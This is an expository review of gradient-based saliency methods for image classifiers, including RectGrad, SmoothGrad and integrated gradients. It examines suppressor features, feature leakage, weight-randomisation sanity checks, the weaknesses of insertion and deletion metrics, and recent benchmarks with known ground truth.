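Some pixels help a network even though they carry no information about the label by themselves. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with a signal $s$ and a disturbance $d$. The network receives $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$, and recovers the signal exactly by computing $x_1-x_2$. With $s=1$ and $d=3$, the inputs are $(4,3)$ and the output is 1. Setting the second input to zero raises the output to 4. The gradient $(1,-1)$ is correct, although $x_2$ alone reveals nothing about $s$.

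Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. According to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), background pixels that reflect the lighting could be suppressors in photographs. The random patch can't be one, because its values are unrelated to the rest of the picture.

An older remedy for linear models, which Gjølbye and colleagues extend to nonlinear ones, multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. If $s$ and $d$ are independent with variance 1, this gives

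$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The new map is cleaner and correctly shows which input varies with the signal, which is useful to a scientist who wants to know where the information is. But an engineer who used it to predict what happens when $x_2$ changes would get the wrong answer.

### Object features, background features and ReLU units

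Kim and colleagues' second argument was based on how much each part of the picture affects the decision. They outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images, ten per class. Then they hid either object features or background features inside the network, a few at a time, and tracked the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, averaged over 50 random orders. Hiding object features changed the lead more than hiding background features.

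This is evidence that the background matters less in total, but averaging could cancel out the effects of individual pixels. Suppose half of the background features each add 1 to the lead and the other half each subtract 1. Hiding them in random order leaves the average lead unchanged at every stage, although every feature has an effect. A speckled map would show features of alternating sign like these.

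Kim and colleagues also looked at the network's internal feature maps and saw background features pass through about as often as object features, though they didn't count them. They attribute this to the ReLU units. A pixel can have a nonzero derivative only if a chain of active units connects it to the output, and a unit is active whenever its input is positive, however small. Suppose an object unit has activation 5 and output weight 1, while a background unit has activation 0.1 and output weight −0.8. Their contributions to the score are 5 and −0.08, but their derivatives are 1 and −0.8, which makes the background unit look nearly as important as the object unit.

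Their method, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, blocks such units on the way back from the score to the image. Let $a_i$ be a unit's activation and $R_i^{(l+1)}$ the gradient that reaches it from the output side. An ordinary ReLU passes the gradient on if $a_i>0$. RectGrad has a stricter condition:

$$R_i^{(l)}=\begin{cases}R_i^{(l+1)}&\text{if } a_i^{(l)}R_i^{(l+1)}>\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

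The threshold $\tau$ is a percentile of the products in each layer, usually the 98th. At the input layer, RectGrad multiplies the result by the pixel values and keeps only positive numbers.

For example, suppose four units with activations $(3,2,1,0)$ feed the score $a_1+10a_2-100a_3+1000a_4$. The products of activation and gradient are 3, 20, −100 and 0. With the threshold at the 74th percentile, only the second unit passes. The third has by far the largest effect, but RectGrad drops it because the effect is negative. Kim and colleagues justify this by noting that the network predicts the class with the largest logit, so the units that matter are those that raise it. Still, such a map can't show what lowers the score.

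To test the pixel rankings, the researchers removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels from every CIFAR-10 image, trained new networks on what was left and measured their accuracy. They removed the highest-ranked pixels in one version of the test and the lowest-ranked in the other. Each version's score is an area, and lower is better for both.

| Map | Highest-ranked removed | Lowest-ranked removed |
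|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient map | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| IG | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

RectGrad clearly outperformed the other methods when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed, but it barely beat gradient times input when the highest-ranked pixels were removed. SmoothGrad's ranking was hardly better than a random one in this test, even though its maps usually look much cleaner than gradient maps.

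### Gradients where an object could have been

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) improved on this kind of test by comparing the pixels with the largest derivatives to those with the smallest. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli kept only the top $k$ percent of pixels in each image, retrained the network and recorded its accuracy, then did the same with the bottom $k$ percent. The first accuracy minus the second is positive if pixels with large derivatives carry more information about the label.

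For ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when $k$ was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest derivatives were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. For adversarially trained ResNets, the difference was positive and grew with the size of the alterations used in training.

These results depend on what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the informative pixels are known. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a fixed square pattern unrelated to the class. Networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blacking out the square pattern changed almost none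 of their predictions.

The gradient maps of ordinary networks nevertheless marked both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues then made a version of the images in which the digit was always on top. Ordinary networks trained on these images had maps that marked only the digit. So the gradient on the square pattern arises because digits appear in that position in other images. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage.

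The effect is easy to calculate on a simplified dataset where each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is $+1$ or $-1$, which gives the class, and the rest are 0. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly. Its gradient is 1 at all five positions, although only one of them is nonzero in any input. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer has an optimal solution whose gradient is likewise equally large at every position where the signal can occur and zero elsewhere.

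A network that has to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every number can't use this sum. If the true signal is 1, an attacker can lower all five numbers by 0.35 and bring the sum to −0.75. A function that ignores small values withstands the attack:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-0.35)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i-0.35)\Big]$$

After the attack, the signal is 0.65 and contributes 0.30, while the other four numbers contribute nothing. On the original input, the gradient is 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else. The robust network has a cleaner map because it computes a different function, so its map is not evidence that the ordinary network's map was wrong.

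The leaked gradient correctly measures how the score would change if strokes of a digit began to appear in the other block. Shah and colleagues accept this, but warn that a user would read the map as evidence that the square pattern itself was relevant. SmoothGrad, IG and occlusion leaked too. Since occlusion involves no derivative, its leakage means the ordinary networks' scores must depend on the square pattern to some extent, even if their predictions don't.

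Shah and colleagues also found that randomness left over from the starting weights can't explain much of the leakage. Gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training, and the two were uncorrelated.

### Clean maps that barely depend on the network

A map can also be clean because it reflects the photograph rather than what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the trained weights of Inception v3 with random ones. They worked back from the output layer toward the image in 17 stages and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that explains what the network learned should change substantially as the weights are randomized.

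When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, the gradient map changed, but the guided backpropagation map of a bird stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU unit and produces some of the sharpest maps. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the digits, although the networks had learned nothing general about digits.

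With IG and gradient times input, the bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But the correlation between signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The multiplier explains the difference. If an object pixel has brightness 0.9, a background pixel has brightness 0.1, and both have random derivatives of about 1 or −1, the products have sizes of about 0.9 and 0.1, and the network affects only their signs.

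Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues confirmed this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021). When they left out the multiplier, the structural similarity between IG maps before and after randomisation dropped by almost half.

Edges can appear in a saliency map even when the gradient isn't multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that has one 3 × 3 filter, ReLU units and a sum. The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel depends only on which of the nine units whose inputs include it are active. In a uniform region, these units are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

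RectGrad needs particular scrutiny because with $\tau=0$ it is the same as guided backpropagation times input with negative values removed. Kim and colleagues argue that a high threshold avoids the problem. As evidence, they altered images slightly so that the network's prediction changed, and RectGrad's maps usually changed as well. When they didn't, the other methods' maps hardly changed either.

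### The critique of the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. When an image contains only a digit, a random network that represents the image reasonably well may respond mainly to the digit, which a correct map of the trained network should also mark. Similar maps from the two networks are then no evidence against the method.

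They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, the network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image held a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and separate networks learned to name the digit or the shape. A third placed two photographs together, only one of which determined the label. On the tasks with two objects, guided backpropagation and the gradient map both marked the relevant one. On all three tasks, the guided backpropagation maps looked clearly different from those of a random network.

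The critique shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But the original worry remains, because on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where users most often look at such maps, the method still gives nearly the same picture for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that passing the test may be too weak a requirement, since both methods pass on suitable tasks. Their evidence is also limited to a handful of maps judged by eye.

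### What insertion and deletion scores miss

Insertion and deletion scores do involve the network, but they use only the order in which the map ranks the pixels. *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) uses a typical procedure, which starts by sorting the pixels by importance. The maps $(10,1,0)$ and $(3,2.9,2.8)$ therefore get the same score, although the first singles out one pixel and the second is almost flat. That is how Entropy-Regularized IG could roughly tie with the strongest competing method on these tests while being far more stable.

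The scores also depend on what replaces a removed pixel. Let $F=2a-3b$, where $a$ is white (1) and $b$ is black (0), so the output is 2. Painting $a$ black lowers the output to 0, and painting $b$ black changes nothing. Painting $b$ white lowers the output to −1, and painting $a$ white changes nothing. So a black fill favours a map that ranks $a$ first, while a white fill favours one that ranks $b$ first. *A matter of attitude* (2023) reports this pattern in real networks. Replacing pixels with black did more damage when the map showed positive gradients, and replacing them with white did more damage when it showed negative ones.

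Both fills produce images unlike any in the training data. *EvalAttAI* (2023) warns that the choice of fill can drastically alter accuracy in unintended ways, so a steep drop may come from the unfamiliar image rather than the loss of an important pixel. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses a blurred fill to reduce the problem, and recommends visual assessment as the gold standard for comparing maps. That advice is hard to accept because, in the randomisation tests, a map could still look convincing after the network's weights were randomised.

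The insertion and deletion scores can give conflicting results for the same fix. With DeepLIFT, the backward fix for strided layers in *Smooth Deep Saliency* improved the insertion score by 0.84% but worsened the deletion score by 16.2%. The choice of score can therefore determine whether the smoother map appears more or less faithful.

Retraining the network on the altered images avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it introduces the same uncertainty as in the work of Shah and colleagues. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, removing one does not reduce the retrained network's accuracy, even if the original network relied entirely on that pixel.

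### Stability without faithfulness

Max-sensitivity measures a map's stability without comparing the map with the network's output, so a constant map scores perfectly. Shah and colleagues add that a correct explanation of an unstable network has to be unstable too.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues report that the max-sensitivity of IG on Inception, averaged over ten images, was 0.289 with trained weights and 0.318 with every layer random. By this measure, a map of a working classifier and a map of a random function are almost equally good.

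They also measured infidelity, the squared error when a map is used to predict changes in the network's output. Unlike max-sensitivity, this measure takes the network's output into account. But randomising only the last layer lowered infidelity from 2.84 to 0.064, which counts as an improvement, probably because the random layer produced smaller outputs and therefore smaller errors. Comparing infidelity between networks therefore requires a common output scale.

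The meaning of a SmoothGrad map also depends on whether the gradients keep their signs when they are averaged. Sarpong and Commey point out that an average of absolute values, unlike the signed average, isn't the gradient of any smoothed model. If a pixel's derivative is 5 in half of the noisy copies and −5 in the rest, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 5. The absolute average can be just as stable, but it keeps the fluctuation that SmoothGrad is supposed to remove.

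### Recent benchmarks with known answers

Researchers have continued to build images in which they know where the information is. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to identify the class. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in a third no image did. Networks trained on the first set clearly used the watermark. Their classification score (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark was uninformative.

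The attribution maps hardly reflected this. In all three groups, pixels under a watermark got about twice the average attribution. For integrated gradients, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 64% of the variation in this measure. Whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training explained 2%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge filter, which is computed from the image without using the network.

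Much of this probably comes from the multiplier. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that black was 1 and white was 0, the watermark lowered IG's attribution in that region for networks from the first two sets. They also took absolute values before measuring. The randomisation tests suggest that doing so discards the part of an IG map that depends most on the network, so signed maps might have separated the groups better.

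Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, compared noise-reducing methods more directly on four tasks. Three use 8 × 8 images from the XAI-TRIS benchmark, in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. In the first, the shape is brighter than its surroundings; in the second, it multiplies the random background; in the third, it appears at a random place and angle. The fourth task uses computer-generated scenes from CLEVR-XAI and a ResNet18 that classifies them by whether metal or rubber objects dominate. The table gives each method's overlap with the true region (intersection over union, higher is better).

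| Task | Random map | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter shape | 0.059 | 0.201 | 0.181 | 0.218 |
| Multiplied background | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.165 | 0.048 |
| Moving shape | 0.061 | 0.225 | 0.242 | 0.540 |
| Metal or rubber | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.179 | 0.109 |

Neither SmoothGrad nor IG consistently improved on the gradient map. SmoothGrad helped a lot on the multiplied background, where the derivatives vary with the random values behind the shape, but did slightly worse than the gradient map on the simplest task. IG was by far the best method on the moving shape but worse than random on two other tasks.

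Insertion scores barely reflected these differences. On the multiplied background, SmoothGrad overlapped the true region 3.4 times as well as IG, but its insertion score was slightly lower, at 0.630 against 0.636. On the metal and rubber scenes, the gradient map, IG and a random map all scored 0.503.

SmoothGrad's lead on those scenes is weaker than it looks. The objects cover 16.2% of the pixels, so a map that marked every pixel would have an overlap of about 0.162, close to SmoothGrad's 0.179. SmoothGrad's brightest pixel fell on an object in only 10.8% of images, below both the 16.2% expected by chance and the gradient map's 28.2%. Smoothing may have raised the overlap mainly by spreading the attribution over a larger area.

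Edge filters also do well on some of these benchmarks. On larger XAI-TRIS images with moving shapes and a smooth random background, Gjølbye and colleagues found that two such filters matched or beat every attribution method, because the shapes have sharp outlines. The filters failed on brain scans with artificial lesions that lacked clear edges. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* adds that many benchmarks avoid realistic correlations between object and background, so they leave out suppressors that may be useful to a network.

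One of Katakam's own methods shows how far a test with a known answer can mislead. It squares the gradient of every training image, averages the results and uses that single map for all images. The map had the best overlap of any method on the multiplied background, 0.337, because the shapes there always occupy the same positions. It is also perfectly stable, since it does not depend on the image being explained. On the moving shape, its overlap fell to 0.080, barely above the random map's 0.061.
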